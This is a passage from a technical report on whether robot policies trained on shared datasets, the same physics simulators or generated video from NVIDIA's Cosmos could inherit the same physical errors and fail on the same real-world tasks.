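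Suppose the policies rely entirely on the camera angle. A policy trained on P then fails whenever it sees a near bowl from the right or a far bowl from the left, which is half of the tests. A policy trained on Q fails on the other half. Two policies trained on the same set would therefore fail together on 50% of the tests, and two trained on different sets would never fail together. If failures were independent, any two policies would fail together on 25% of the tests. The gap could not arise because some combinations are harder than others, since each combination is familiar to half of the policies.

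Real policies would probably fall between these extremes, and real datasets differ in less tidy ways than P and Q. The test would show how large the effect of sharing can be, but not its actual size for DROID.

RoboArena is a practical starting point for that comparison. Anyone can submit a policy, and it runs on its developer's own computers, so a company could take part without releasing its model. It would be hard to find a policy that was trained on other recordings and still worked on DROID's robot. A policy that failed at almost every task because the arm and cameras were unfamiliar would be useless for comparison. Researchers could instead train a new policy on other recordings of the same type of arm, ideally starting from a model unrelated to PaliGemma, and count how often it fails on the tasks that the DROID policies fail.

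## Do robots trained in the same simulator inherit the same physical errors?

Policies pick up quirks of the simulator they train in. In one experiment, humanoid policies that succeeded every time in their training simulator succeeded only 4% of the time in another. It is unknown whether such quirks make robots from several makers fail at the same real-world tasks.

### How a simulator computes a movement

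Isaac Lab, which NVIDIA built on top of the simulator Isaac Sim, runs thousands of copies of a scene so that a policy can practise in all of them at once. The *physics engine* calculates how things move. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the software, describes an engine called PhysX.

Suppose a simulated gripper has to lift a cup. The developer gives the cup a mass, a friction coefficient and two shapes. The detailed shape is for the images, and the engine uses a simpler *collision shape* to detect contact. The collision shape is often the convex hull, the shape cling film would take if stretched around the cup. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 methods for training robot hands, explains that a hull fills in hollows (Abuelsamen, 2026). A simulated finger therefore can't reach inside the cup.

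The engine advances time in small steps. *TRANSIC* (2024), which trains a robot arm to assemble furniture, uses steps of 1/120 of a second. At each step, the engine first works out how everything would move if nothing were touching. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, give the usual formula:

v_free = v + M⁻¹(τ − b)Δt

where v is the current velocity, M describes the masses, τ is the force from the motors, b covers gravity and the effects of the robot's own motion, and Δt is the length of the step. In 1/120 of a second, gravity adds about 8 cm per second to the speed of a falling cup.

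The engine then finds the collision shapes that touch, and a *contact solver* looks for forces that obey two rules. Under the non-penetration rule, surfaces may not overlap, and they can push each other apart but not pull. Under Coulomb's law of friction,

‖λ_T‖ ≤ μλ_N

where λ_N is the force pressing the surfaces together, λ_T is the friction force along them and μ is the friction coefficient. If the surfaces slide, friction takes its maximum value and points against the sliding. The engine applies these forces, moves everything and starts the next step.

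To hold a 300-gram cup between two fingers, a robot has to press with at least 2.9 newtons per finger if the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.5. A policy trained in a simulator with that value might learn that 3.5 newtons is enough. If μ is 0.3 for the real cup, each finger has to press with at least 4.9 newtons, so the robot drops it.

These rules are hard to solve exactly, because the force at one contact affects the motion at the others and a contact can switch suddenly between sticking, sliding and separating. Engines therefore approximate them, using different methods.

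### What PhysX, MuJoCo and Newton approximate

PhysX began as an engine for games and animation, where, according to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), realistic-looking motion mattered more than accurate contact. Under Coulomb's law, the maximum friction is the same in every direction, so for a given pressing force the possible friction forces fill a circle. PhysX and several other engines replace the circle with a straight-sided shape, typically a square. In the version Le Lidec and colleagues describe, friction is correct along two directions but can be 41% too strong along the diagonals. A block with a friction coefficient of 0.6 should start to slide when the slope reaches about 31°, but along a diagonal it could stay put up to about 40°.

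PhysX also solves contacts one by one and repeats the process a fixed number of times. When a hand grips an object at many points, such solvers can produce false forces that jam the object in place until it slips.

MuJoCo, an engine popular with researchers, keeps the circle but makes contact slightly soft. A resting object sinks a little into the table, and a sliding object floats above it by about the time step × the friction coefficient × the sliding speed. With a time step of 2 milliseconds, a friction coefficient of 0.6 and a speed of half a metre per second, the gap is 0.6 millimetres. Softness makes the equations easier to solve, but Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo's way of setting it has no physical justification.

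Isaac Lab 3.0 offers the open-source engine Newton as an alternative to PhysX, and one of Newton's several solvers is a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. Abuelsamen therefore warns that a policy "trained in Isaac Lab" may have learned from either PhysX's approximations or MuJoCo's. According to Docca, the closer integration with Newton in version 3.0, released in November 2026, allows Isaac Lab to model cables, cloth and complex robotic hands, though the 2025 paper already lists cloth and soft bodies among PhysX's features.

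A physics engine can also contain bugs. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that correctly placed a can in a basket, but the can then shot out at 22 metres per second. PhysX had calculated that the can overlapped the basket's wall by about 2 centimetres, although they weren't touching, and had pushed them apart within a single simulation step. The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX 5.3.1 that mishandled the small pieces of a thin wall. Using the threshold from version 5.4.0 reduced the number of scripted demonstrations with such an error from 18 to 1.

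The researchers also placed the can at 300 resting positions in the basket, without a robot. PhysX threw the can out in 91% of these tests and MuJoCo, with its default settings, in 5%. But PhysX never threw it out when the researchers limited how fast the engine could separate objects to 0.1 metres per second, and MuJoCo threw it out in 42% of tests when they made its contacts stiffer. In this case the settings mattered as much as the engine. Two robot makers using the old version of PhysX could both train with this error, while a third with a lower speed limit would avoid it.

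For ordinary objects, the engines agree more often. *RFW-W* (2026) tested 2,257 digital objects by dropping them from three heights in PyBullet, MuJoCo, Genesis and Isaac Sim, with the same physical properties and collision shapes in each. It checked whether each object moved, turned or overlapped with another surface by more than set limits. The result was the same in all four engines for 81% of objects. MuJoCo and Isaac Sim results matched for 91%, but one result was so common that about 81% would have matched by chance.

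Agreement between engines doesn't show that they match reality. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) compared several engines with motion-capture recordings and judged that they simulated the robot arm's movement well but contact between objects poorly. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) tested Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet against real collisions. *ROS-PyBullet Interface* (2022), whose own software uses Bullet, concludes from that study that Bullet and Drake are the better choices for impacts. Neither the 2018 nor the 2021 study tested PhysX, so they don't show how accurate Isaac is.

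### Wrong values and missing physics

A *parameter error* is a wrong value in an otherwise suitable model, so correcting the value removes the error. If a developer sets the friction coefficient μ to 0.6 for a block whose real value is 0.4, the simulated block starts to slide at a tilt of about 31° and the real one at about 22°.

In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of tests for a low-cost arm, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 put an object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts but only 3 of 9 real ones. The paper attributes this largely to the real plastic bin being far lighter than the simulated one, which made it easy for the robot to push out of place. The simulated bin's incorrect mass also made Physical Intelligence's π0.5 look better in simulation than it was.

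A simulator has a *structural error* when no setting can make it reproduce a real behaviour. If it treats a towel as a rigid sheet, no choice of mass or friction will make the towel fold. Stick-slip contact can cause a less obvious error. Suppose a real drawer resists with 6 newtons until it starts to move and 4 newtons afterwards, so it jerks when a robot pulls it open. A simulator with a single friction coefficient gives the drawer the same resistance before and after it starts to move. At 6 newtons the moving drawer is too stiff, and at 4 the drawer is too easy to start.

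Aljalbout and colleagues list other effects that simulators often omit, including worn parts, temperature changes and the drop in battery voltage under load. The voltage drop reduces the force a motor can produce, so a robot may lack the strength for fast movements it managed in simulation. Makers that omit the same effect can still see different failures, because their motors and gears wear at different rates.

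Whether an error is structural depends on the engine. A simulator with separate friction values for a resting and a moving drawer could reproduce the jerk. Similarly, a maker that switches from rigid objects to Isaac Lab 3.0's cables removes a structural error but may introduce a parameter error, because it still has to find the right stiffness for each cable.

### What domain randomisation fixes

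*Domain randomisation* varies a simulator's settings during training so that a policy can't depend on one value. If μ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, a policy that presses with 3.5 newtons will drop the cup in some practice runs, and it will learn to press with about 5. Formally, training maximises the average return

E[J(π, ξ)]

where ξ stands for the simulator's settings and the average is over the range the developer chose. This works well for parameter errors if the range includes the real values. A wide range has a cost, though. A policy that always presses with 5 newtons may crush a paper cup.

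Randomisation can't remove a structural error, because no value of ξ produces the missing behaviour. Varying one friction coefficient so that resistance ranges from 4 to 6 newtons gives the policy looser and stiffer drawers, but never one that jerks. Randomisation may still help indirectly. Developers often give simulated robots random pushes, and a policy that learns to recover from those may also cope with the jerk.

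Makers could share a parameter error if they randomise over the same range. *SKooP* (2026), a method for training legged robots, varied friction from 1.0 to 3.0 in Isaac Gym, the predecessor of Isaac Lab. The block with μ = 0.6 is well below that range, so training included no surface that slippery. Makers that copied these settings would have the same gap.

The same paper reports that Isaac Gym sets a motor's rotor inertia (the rotor's resistance to changes in speed) to zero by default, and that this value made the robot fail in MuJoCo. Multiplying the value by a random factor to randomise it would not help, since the result would always be zero.

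Isaac Lab could make such overlap more common. According to NVIDIA's paper, researchers had often written their own tools for randomisation and motor modelling, which duplicated work. Isaac Lab supplies these tools and a library of ready-made objects. This probably prevents many mistakes but also removes a source of differences between projects. If the library's cup weighs 300 grams and two robot makers each vary that weight by up to 20%, both will train on cups of 240 to 360 grams, and neither will train on a 10-gram paper cup. Isaac Lab 3.0 also lets AI agents set up training scenes from ready-made objects, so fewer people might check the objects' physical values.

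In the survey of robot hands, 35 of the 113 methods used Isaac Gym, which shows how concentrated research can become. But the survey doesn't report how many kept the default settings, and the settings stated in a paper can differ from those in its code. Abuelsamen found one project whose code varied the noise in joint readings four times as widely as its paper stated, and another whose code set to zero a random disturbance described in its paper. Some projects also widen each randomization range automatically as the policy improves, so the final ranges depend on the policy's progress as well as the starting values.

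### Policies that change simulators

Running a policy in another simulator is an easy way to find out how much it depends on one engine. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid policies to copy 14 human motions. An attempt failed if, at any moment, the robot's body was on average more than half a metre away from the intended motion. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

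| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100 | 32 | 23 | 50 |
| Isaac Sim | 14 | 96 | 60 | 4 |
| Genesis | 4 | 72 | 100 | 12 |

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, and Lei and colleagues matched their settings as closely as they could, but policies still transferred poorly between them. Policies trained in Isaac Sim did better in Genesis than in Isaac Gym. A shared engine name is therefore a poor guide to whether two policies learned the same physics.

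The policies in the table were trained without domain randomisation. Most makers would use it, so the results probably overstate the problem for real products. Lei and colleagues also tested a single motion with randomisation. In MuJoCo, a randomised policy from Isaac Gym and one from Isaac Sim each succeeded 10% of the time, while a policy trained in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis together succeeded every time. Across all 14 motions, training in the three simulators gave 56% success in MuJoCo, compared with 50% for Isaac Gym alone, so most of the improvement was over training in Isaac Sim or Genesis alone.

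Lei and colleagues also argue mathematically that training in several simulators brings a policy closer to reality. Their argument assumes that the real world is closer to some mixture of the simulators than to any one of them. Suppose simulator A misplaces a foot by 4 millimetres on stairs and is exact on slopes, while simulator B does the reverse. Training equally in both gives an average error of 2 millimetres on each, so the worst-case error falls from 4 millimetres to 2. If both are wrong by 4 millimetres on stairs, the average error there is still 4. Mixing simulators helps when they are wrong in different situations, but it helps much less with an effect that all of them leave out, such as wear.

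A policy can also show different faults in different simulators. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) ran the same policy for a four-legged robot in two simulators. The robot's body swung from side to side in Isaac Gym, and its feet drifted in MuJoCo while it stood still. Changing a friction setting in MuJoCo nearly eliminated the drift but, according to the paper, gave the feet unrealistic grip.

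How well grasping policies transfer between simulators varies with the method. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) tested policies in Isaac Gym after training them in Bullet to receive objects from people. An existing method's success rate fell below 20%, often because it missed the object or gripped only part of it, while the paper's own method kept a higher rate. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) reports that a policy for grasping mugs by the handle, trained with PhysX in Isaac Lab, still performed well under Newton. But a standard lifting movement took over once the gripper had touched both sides of the handle, so the test mainly measured how well the policy approached and closed on the mug.

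These studies don't count how often two policies fail on the same attempts, and success rates alone can't show it. Researchers could measure this with few resources by running the four-policy test described earlier with simulators in place of datasets. They would train the policies in two simulators and test them in a third that stands in for the real world.

### Corrections from real robots

Robot makers rarely have to rely on a simulator's original settings, because they can measure how their robot moves and adjust the simulator to match. Abuelsamen describes an experiment that ranked simulated models by how accurately they predicted a real robot's movements. The policy from the best model grasped the object in 8 of 10 real attempts, and the policy from the worst model grasped it in none.

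Recordings of a real robot can also correct a simulator where the physics is hard to model. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) describes a robot that moves with artificial muscles. The researchers trained neural networks on recordings of the robot to predict how its muscles would behave, then used the networks inside a simulator to train policies. The robot learned to catch a ball in a cup and return table-tennis balls. Its table-tennis policy performed as well as an earlier one trained on the real robot, but needed much less real data.

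ASAP, a 2025 humanoid project that supplied the motions for *PolySim*, also learns a correction from real trials. TRANSIC learns from corrections made while the real robot is working. Developers can also mix simulated data with real demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that this raised average success from 45% to 83% across six real tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid.

Corrections like these should make different makers' robots less alike. If two makers start with Isaac Gym's rotor inertia of zero and each measures its own motors, they will end up with different, more accurate values. But a correction covers only what the robot did in the recordings, so a maker that never recorded its robot on a wet floor could keep the simulator's error on wet floors.

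Some developers also add a second simulator. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes a legged robot first trained in Isaac Lab. The researchers then trained a new policy to imitate that behaviour in a MuJoCo model they had checked against the real robot, and ran that policy on the robot without further training. The robot would count as a user of Isaac Lab, although its final policy learned its physics from MuJoCo.

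### Why walking transfers better than handling

The best argument against worrying about shared physical errors is that many policies work on real robots straight from simulation. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) trained policies in MuJoCo and ran them on robots including the Booster T1 humanoid and the Franka arm. It also credits Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab with a wide range of real-world results. Aljalbout and colleagues describe drone policies trained in simulation that beat human racing champions. If each engine's errors were serious for these tasks, success on real robots should be much rarer.

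Walking seems to tolerate errors in how a simulator models contact. Le Lidec and colleagues tested different contact models on a simulated four-legged robot. The choice of model had almost no effect on how well the robot kept to its intended speed on flat ground, and differences appeared only on rough, slippery ground. A walking robot makes a few brief contacts with ground far heavier than itself, and it can correct a small slip with its next step.

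A hand gripping an object makes many sustained contacts at once with something much lighter than itself. In a test that Abuelsamen describes, researchers closed a simulated robot hand around a capsule in several physics engines and looked for the longest time step at which the hand kept its grip. The longest steps differed between engines by a factor of 500. MuJoCo had the longest, but its developers ran the test and cautioned that the other engines might do better with different settings.

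Real-world results for assembly are promising but harder to assess. MicroAGI, which trains an arm to swap Ethernet cables, uses an automated system to build its training scenes in Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton and adjust them to match the real setup. NVIDIA's announcement includes no success rate. Handling cables and connectors depends on bending, friction and tight fits, so it would be a much tougher test of shared physics than walking across a floor.

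### The missing comparison on real robots

None of these studies compares the real-world failures of policies trained in one simulator with those of policies trained in different ones. *PolySim* comes closest. Lei and colleagues ran policies, each trained in several simulators, on a Unitree G1 humanoid, and all of them worked without further training. But they reported no real-world trials of a policy trained in only one simulator, so it isn't clear that the extra simulators made a difference.

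Even a real failure may have little to do with physics. Abuelsamen finds that where researchers have identified the cause of a failure in robot hands, it is usually sensing or the motors. In DeXtreme, a project that taught a hand to turn a cube, the hand and cube overlapped when researchers replayed real movements in the simulator. The DeXtreme paper attributes this to errors in the camera system's estimates of the cube's position, although the project is often cited as evidence of bad contact simulation.

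To compare physics engines fairly, researchers could run policies trained in two of them on one type of robot and count shared failures on tasks that depend on contact, such as pulling a sticky drawer or gripping a slippery cup. Every policy would receive the same exact measurements of the object's position, so that poor vision can't explain a shared failure. Researchers would also need to record each policy's engine version, solver settings and randomisation ranges.

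## What errors can generated video pass on to many robots?

If a video generator shows cups rising without being touched, robots that several makers train on its clips could all learn the same bad grasp. NVIDIA's experiments found that training on generated video made real robots considerably more successful, but they did not measure whether policies trained on the same generator's videos fail on the same tasks.

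Robot makers can create training data with Cosmos by changing the look of an existing clip or by generating a new one from a picture and an instruction.

### Repainting an existing clip

Suppose a maker has a simulated clip of a robot lifting a cup and a record of the robot's movements. Software reduces the clip to guides: the outlines of objects, a blurred copy, the distance to each point, and a map of which pixels belong to which object. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer2.5 model then generates a new video that follows these guides and a written description of the scene. The maker pairs the new video with the original movements. In this way, the maker can turn one recording into dozens of demonstrations with different settings, such as a sunny kitchen instead of a grey laboratory.

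Training on generated video can help a robot a lot. In *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA trained a two-armed robot to put an apple in a bowl, using 100 recordings of people steering it and five versions of each repainted by a video model. The researchers then tested the robot three times in each of ten settings, nine of which had different objects, tablecloths, lighting or backgrounds. It succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts, compared with 5 after training with ordinary image edits, such as changes in brightness and contrast, and 1 after training with no edits. The difference in totals is convincing, but three attempts are too few to compare settings. For example, the robot succeeded only once with a beige tablecloth, but all three times when the researchers combined that tablecloth with a different fruit and bowl.

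The original recordings in that experiment came from a real robot, so the apple moved as a real apple does. If the original clip comes from a simulator, repainting makes it look realistic but keeps the simulator's physics, so a simulated cup that never slips won't slip in any repainted version. Repainting can also create a new error. If the description turns a plastic cup into a glass one, the cup still moves like plastic, and the policy gets a demonstration of glass with the wrong weight and friction.

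The model sometimes also changes what is in the scene. An earlier version, Cosmos-Transfer1, added a distorted black car to a street, though neither the guides nor the description included one, and drew a truck in place of a pedestrian. Cosmos-Transfer2.5 did not make these mistakes. In a robot's training data, an invented bottle in the arm's path would be harmful because the recorded movement would go straight through it.

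Smaller shifts seem common. NVIDIA compared the areas that objects occupied before and after repainting in 600 test videos. With all four guides, the shared area averaged 76% of the combined area, although some of the mismatch probably comes from the software that marks the objects. Long clips are harder to repaint because the model generates them in chunks of 93 frames, and errors build up from one chunk to the next. Long tasks are therefore the hardest to repaint well, and they are already scarce in public datasets.

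### Inventing a clip and guessing the movements

*DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind NVIDIA's GR00T-Dreams. Researchers first fine-tune a video generator on recordings of the robot to be trained, so that it learns how that robot looks and moves. The generator then makes videos from photographs and instructions, such as to water some flowers. Another model estimates the robot's movements in these videos, and the policy learns to copy them.

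The model that guesses is usually an *inverse dynamics model*. It takes two frames of the video and outputs the movements that would get the robot from one to the other:

(âₜ, …, âₜ₊ₕ) = f(xₜ, xₜ₊ₕ)

where x is an image, â is a guessed movement and h is the number of steps between the frames. The model learns this from real recordings, where the true movements are known. It receives no instruction and no joint readings.

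Developers can also use *latent actions*, which don't require recorded movements. An encoder compresses the difference between two frames into a short list of numbers, and a decoder uses those numbers and the earlier frame to rebuild the later one. The numbers therefore describe what changed without specifying how each joint moved. In *GR00T N1*, similar numbers represented the same motion, such as moving the right arm to the left, in both robots and people.

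NVIDIA used both kinds of label for the 827 hours of generated video in GR00T N1's training data. A commercial AI model identified the objects in each opening image and proposed tasks of the form "pick up the can from the cutting board and put it in the pan", using only combinations it classed as physically feasible. After the generator made the videos, an AI model checked eight frames from each and rejected videos that did not follow the instruction.

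### From an impossible clip to a bad movement

Suppose the fingers in a generated clip close 2 centimetres to the left of a cup, and the cup rises anyway. Even if the inverse dynamics model infers the arm's movements perfectly, the demonstration teaches the policy to close the gripper 2 centimetres away from the cup.

If the fingers sink into the cup instead, the inverse dynamics model may estimate that the gripper closed further than a solid cup would allow. A real robot that copied this would squeeze too hard. Objects can also vanish while the arm hides them. NVIDIA found that Cosmos-Predict1, an early Cosmos video generator, had this problem when predicting kitchen scenes from the Bridge dataset, and that Cosmos-Predict2.5 did better. A clip in which a cup vanishes behind the arm could teach a policy that it can safely put a plate where the cup stood.

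The check in GR00T N1 would catch a cup that ends up in the wrong place. It would probably miss a brief gap between finger and cup, because it used only eight frames and tested whether the robot had followed the instruction, not whether the physics was realistic.

The inferred movements can be wrong even when the video is right. Jang and colleagues normally trained the inverse dynamics model on the same recordings as the generator. For their tests of new behaviours, those recordings showed only picking and placing, so the model had to infer the movements for ironing a shirt without any recordings of a person steering a robot through that task. Images also show little about force, so an iron pressed lightly can look the same as one pressed hard.

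NVIDIA has measured how well video and movements match in a policy built on Cosmos 3, which predicts both together. According to *Cosmos 3*, the researchers carried out the predicted movements in a simulator and compared the resulting video with the predicted one. The measure was

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 ÷ mean squared error)

with pixel values between 0 and 1. The result was 23.19 decibels for a camera beside the robot and 17.33 for the camera on its wrist. These correspond to typical pixel errors of about 7% and 14% of the brightness range. NVIDIA considers this strong consistency, and the wrist view is harder because new parts of the scene keep coming into sight. But the wrist camera is also the one that sees the fingers most closely, and an average over the whole image says little about the few pixels where a finger meets a cup.

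Rare events are another problem. If a maker has no recordings of a cup tipping over, the generator has to rely on what it learned about this from other data. The procedure in GR00T N1 also favoured successful attempts, because it proposed only feasible tasks and rejected clips that departed from the instruction, which would include most clips of a dropped cup.

### What Cosmos learned from

Hand motion and object handling made up only 16% of the video used to pretrain NVIDIA's Cosmos, according to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025). The rest was nature scenes (20%), navigation (16%), driving (11%), human activity (10%), first-person video (8%), moving cameras (8%), synthetic video (4%) and everything else (7%). NVIDIA selected this video, about 100 million clips, from 20 million hours of footage.

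For Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA started with 35 million hours of video and kept about 4% of clips, down from 30% previously. It removed clips that looked poor, contained too much text or had the wrong amount of motion. It also excluded video games and animation because their physics is unrealistic. This filtering probably improved the generator, but removing poor-looking clips might also remove some of the dim, cluttered footage that most resembles a warehouse robot's view.

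NVIDIA then added robot recordings, including DROID, Bridge and AgiBot World, so a maker that replaces DROID with Cosmos video still keeps some of DROID's gaps. Two of NVIDIA's changes to these recordings may also matter. It removed videos in which almost nothing moved, so the generator had few examples of a robot waiting. It also sped up videos of very slow robots. Playing a clip at twice its original speed makes a falling object appear to accelerate four times as fast, so a generator trained on such clips could show dropped objects falling too quickly. The effect is probably small, since few robot recordings show anything falling.

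Cosmos 3 was first trained on 347.7 million video clips and 767 million images. In the next stage, 46.0% of the real video came from the best of those clips, 43.9% was additional video of robots, driving, people and first-person object handling, and 10.1% showed difficult motion. NVIDIA also added far more simulated data because the generator often handled physical interactions poorly in settings that were rare in its data. The table describes the five simulated datasets NVIDIA made.

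| Dataset | Clips | What it shows | Limits on variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDG-PhyxSim | 76,489 | Dominoes, billiards, collapsing towers and other collisions | 10 types of scene |
| SDG-RobotSim | 208,022 or 386,270 | Robots moving, handling objects and colliding with things | 44% is humanoid motion |
| SDG-DriveSim | 264,000 | Vehicles cutting in, pedestrians, bad weather, emergency vehicles | 9 maps, 10 categories of vehicle |
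| SDG-SynHuman | 236,937 | Digital people in rooms and cities | 198 indoor and 200 outdoor settings |
| SDG-Warehouse | 122,952 | Forklift accidents and near misses, fires, people picking up boxes | 4 scenarios |

*Cosmos 3* gives the lower figure for SDG-RobotSim in its summary and the higher one in its description of the public release. The figure for SDG-PhyxSim is the number of simulation runs, each filmed by four cameras.

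SDG-PhyxSim is the dataset most directly aimed at physics. The main text of *Cosmos 3* describes it as including cloth, liquids and optical effects, but the ten scene types in the appendix all involve rigid objects hitting, rolling or falling. None shows a gripper holding anything. NVIDIA made the clips in Isaac Sim with the PhysX engine, so Cosmos may have learned some of PhysX's contact errors. Running 16 physics calculations per video frame should reduce those errors.

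### What the simulated clips changed

NVIDIA tested whether the simulated clips helped by fine-tuning Cosmos3-Nano, a smaller version of the model, on each of the five datasets separately and then on all of them together. It scored the generated videos on PAIBench-G, a benchmark that combines measures of image quality with questions about what the video shows. The table gives the overall score and the scores for robot and physics prompts.

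| Simulated data added | Overall | Robots | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.67 | 87.37 | 94.58 |
| SDG-PhyxSim | 79.62 | 88.17 | 94.72 |
| SDG-RobotSim | 79.66 | 87.60 | 94.50 |
| SDG-DriveSim | 79.76 | 88.26 | 94.58 |
| SDG-SynHuman | 79.79 | 88.60 | 94.56 |
| SDG-Warehouse | 79.74 | 87.97 | 94.79 |
| All five | 79.77 | 87.68 | 94.67 |

The effects were tiny. All five datasets together raised the overall score by 0.10 points and the physics score by 0.09. Oddly, the robot clips raised the robot score less than any other dataset did and slightly lowered the physics score. Scores for videos of people fell in every version.

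NVIDIA concludes that a mixture works best because each simulator helps with some subjects and hurts others. SDG-PhyxSim, for instance, lowered the score for driving by 1.42 points. That conclusion is reasonable, but the benchmark may not be sensitive enough to detect better physics. The model scored 94.58 on physics prompts before training on any of these clips, which leaves little room to improve. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about robots, because NVIDIA scored only the videos.

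### Testing generated physics

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a harder test built by independent researchers. It compares generated videos with recordings of 66 real experiments on solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. The paper concludes that a model may be able to learn some physical principles from video alone, but that significant challenges remain.

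Each recording lasts eight seconds. A model receives a description and either the first three seconds or a single frame, and has to generate the remaining five seconds. The benchmark then compares the generated video with the real one, measuring where, when and how much things move and how closely the pixels match. Real experiments never repeat exactly, so the researchers filmed each one twice and used the difference between the two takes to set the highest score a model could be expected to reach.

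Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found faults in the test itself. Of the 198 videos used as targets, 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One description mentioned a rotating platform when only the paintbrush on it was rotating. They corrected these and scored each video as

s = ¼ × [min(1, eᵣ ÷ e) + Σ min(1, v ÷ r)]

The sum covers three measures of overlap in motion. For each, v is the overlap between the generated and real videos, and r is the overlap between the two real takes. The pixel error is e for the generated video and eᵣ between the real takes. If the moving areas overlap by 0.6 between the real takes but by only 0.3 between the generated and real videos, the generated video gets half marks on that measure.

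The original version added up the overlaps across all experiments before dividing, so an experiment whose real takes overlapped by 0.9 could add three times as much to the total as one whose real takes overlapped by 0.3.

These corrections changed the ranking of six generators, including Cosmos3-Nano, Wan 2.2 and OpenAI's Sora 2. The correlation between the old and new rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.46, which means that about four of the 15 pairs of models switched order. A maker that chose a generator using the old ranking might have chosen differently with the new one.

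A good score on Physics-IQ would still be weak evidence that a generator's videos can teach a robot to grasp. A gap of 2 centimetres between finger and cup would barely change where and when things move in the video. Some of the benchmark's experiments also involve dominoes and falling balls, which Cosmos 3 was trained on in simulation. WorldPhy's low scores for contact and support are more relevant because they come from robot tasks.

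In NVIDIA's own test, people answer yes-or-no questions about each video, such as whether an object follows a smooth curve. Cosmos3-Super, the larger version of the model, scored 89.6% on videos generated from an image, compared with 89.7% for Google's Veo 3.1 and 94.4% for real videos. On prompts about robots it scored 91.1%, the highest of any generator. Each score is an average over many questions, so it can hide an important failure. A video that passes 15 of 16 questions and fails only on whether the gripper touches the cup would score 94% but be useless as a demonstration.

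The physics scores in *DreamGen* are hard to interpret. Jang and colleagues rated four fine-tuned generators, and Cosmos had the highest physics score or tied for it in three of the four test sets. But each of those physics scores equals the average of two other columns in the same table, which the paper labels as instruction-following scores. Either the labels are wrong or the physics scores don't measure physics separately.

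### Gains on real robots

Despite these errors, generated video raised success rates on real robots in every group of tasks that Jang and colleagues tested. The table gives the averages.

| Robot and tasks | Without generated video | With generated video |
|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, 4 tasks with few recordings | 37% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm, 3 tasks with few recordings | 23% | 37% |
| SO-100 arm, 2 tasks with few recordings | 21% | 45.5% |
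| GR1, 14 new behaviours in a familiar setting | 11.2% | 43.2% |
| GR1, 13 tasks in new settings | 0% | 28.5% |

The tasks in the first three rows included folding towels, wiping up liquid and scooping sweets, which are hard to simulate. The researchers had only 10 to 13 real recordings for most of these tasks and added 40 to 300 generated ones.

The most impressive results were on new behaviours. The generator's training data showed this robot only picking things up and putting them down, in 2,884 recordings. Jang and colleagues generated 50 videos of each new behaviour and trained the policy on those alone. Scores ranged from 10% for closing a lunchbox to 95% for watering flowers, including partial credit such as half a point for picking up the bottle in a pouring task. The comparison policy had not been trained on any demonstrations of these behaviours, so the result shows that generated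 video is much better than having none, but not how it compares with real recordings.

This success also shows how much a policy can depend on a generator. Almost everything this policy learned about watering flowers came from generated video of a robot doing it. If the generator always produces a light plastic watering can, the policy gets no training with a heavy metal one.

Most of the robot experiments in *DreamGen* used Alibaba's Wan2.1, so they are better evidence for the method than for Cosmos. GR00T N1 succeeded in about three-quarters of attempts in two early tests on a real humanoid. It had been trained on recordings, simulation and generated video together, so the tests don't show how much the generated video contributed.

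Jang and colleagues also tried the method in simulation, with up to 333 times as many generated demonstrations as human ones. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of generated videos, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. But making 240,000 clips took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors.

### Does training on synthetic video narrow variety?

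Rare cases may disappear from generated video if developers train each new generator on the output of the last one. Suppose each generator shows glass cups half as often as its training data did. If developers trained every new generator only on the previous one's output, the share of clips with glass cups would fall to about 3% of its original level after five rounds.

Keeping some real video prevents this. Let s be the share of synthetic clips in the training data and a the rate at which a generator reproduces the rare case, so that a is 0.5 here. The share of glass in round n + 1 is

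pₙ₊₁ = (1 − s)p + s × a × pₙ

which settles at (1 − s)p ÷ (1 − s × a). If 36% of the data is synthetic, the share of glass settles at 78% of its original level. That loss is noticeable but doesn't keep growing.

The 36% figure is the share of synthetic images in the second stage of Cosmos 3's training. NVIDIA also trained the part of Cosmos 3 that interprets scenes on simulated traffic clips repainted by an earlier Cosmos model, Cosmos-Transfer2.5. The clips yielded only 3,400 training questions, so their influence is likely to be small.

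Developers can also use synthetic video to make rare cases more common, in which case a is greater than 1. NVIDIA made SDG-DriveSim to do this, since ordinary driving footage contains few emergencies. But all 264,000 clips use the same nine maps and eight pedestrian models. Simulation can add rare events while reducing the variety of places where they happen.

NVIDIA checked how different the simulated clips are from the video Cosmos 3 had already been trained on. It turned each clip into a vector and measured its similarity to the nearest of 20,000 clusters of real video. The average similarity was 0.80 for the real clips and between 0.59 and 0.71 for the simulated datasets. NVIDIA takes this as evidence that simulation fills gaps. Some of the difference may come only from computer graphics looking different from real footage.

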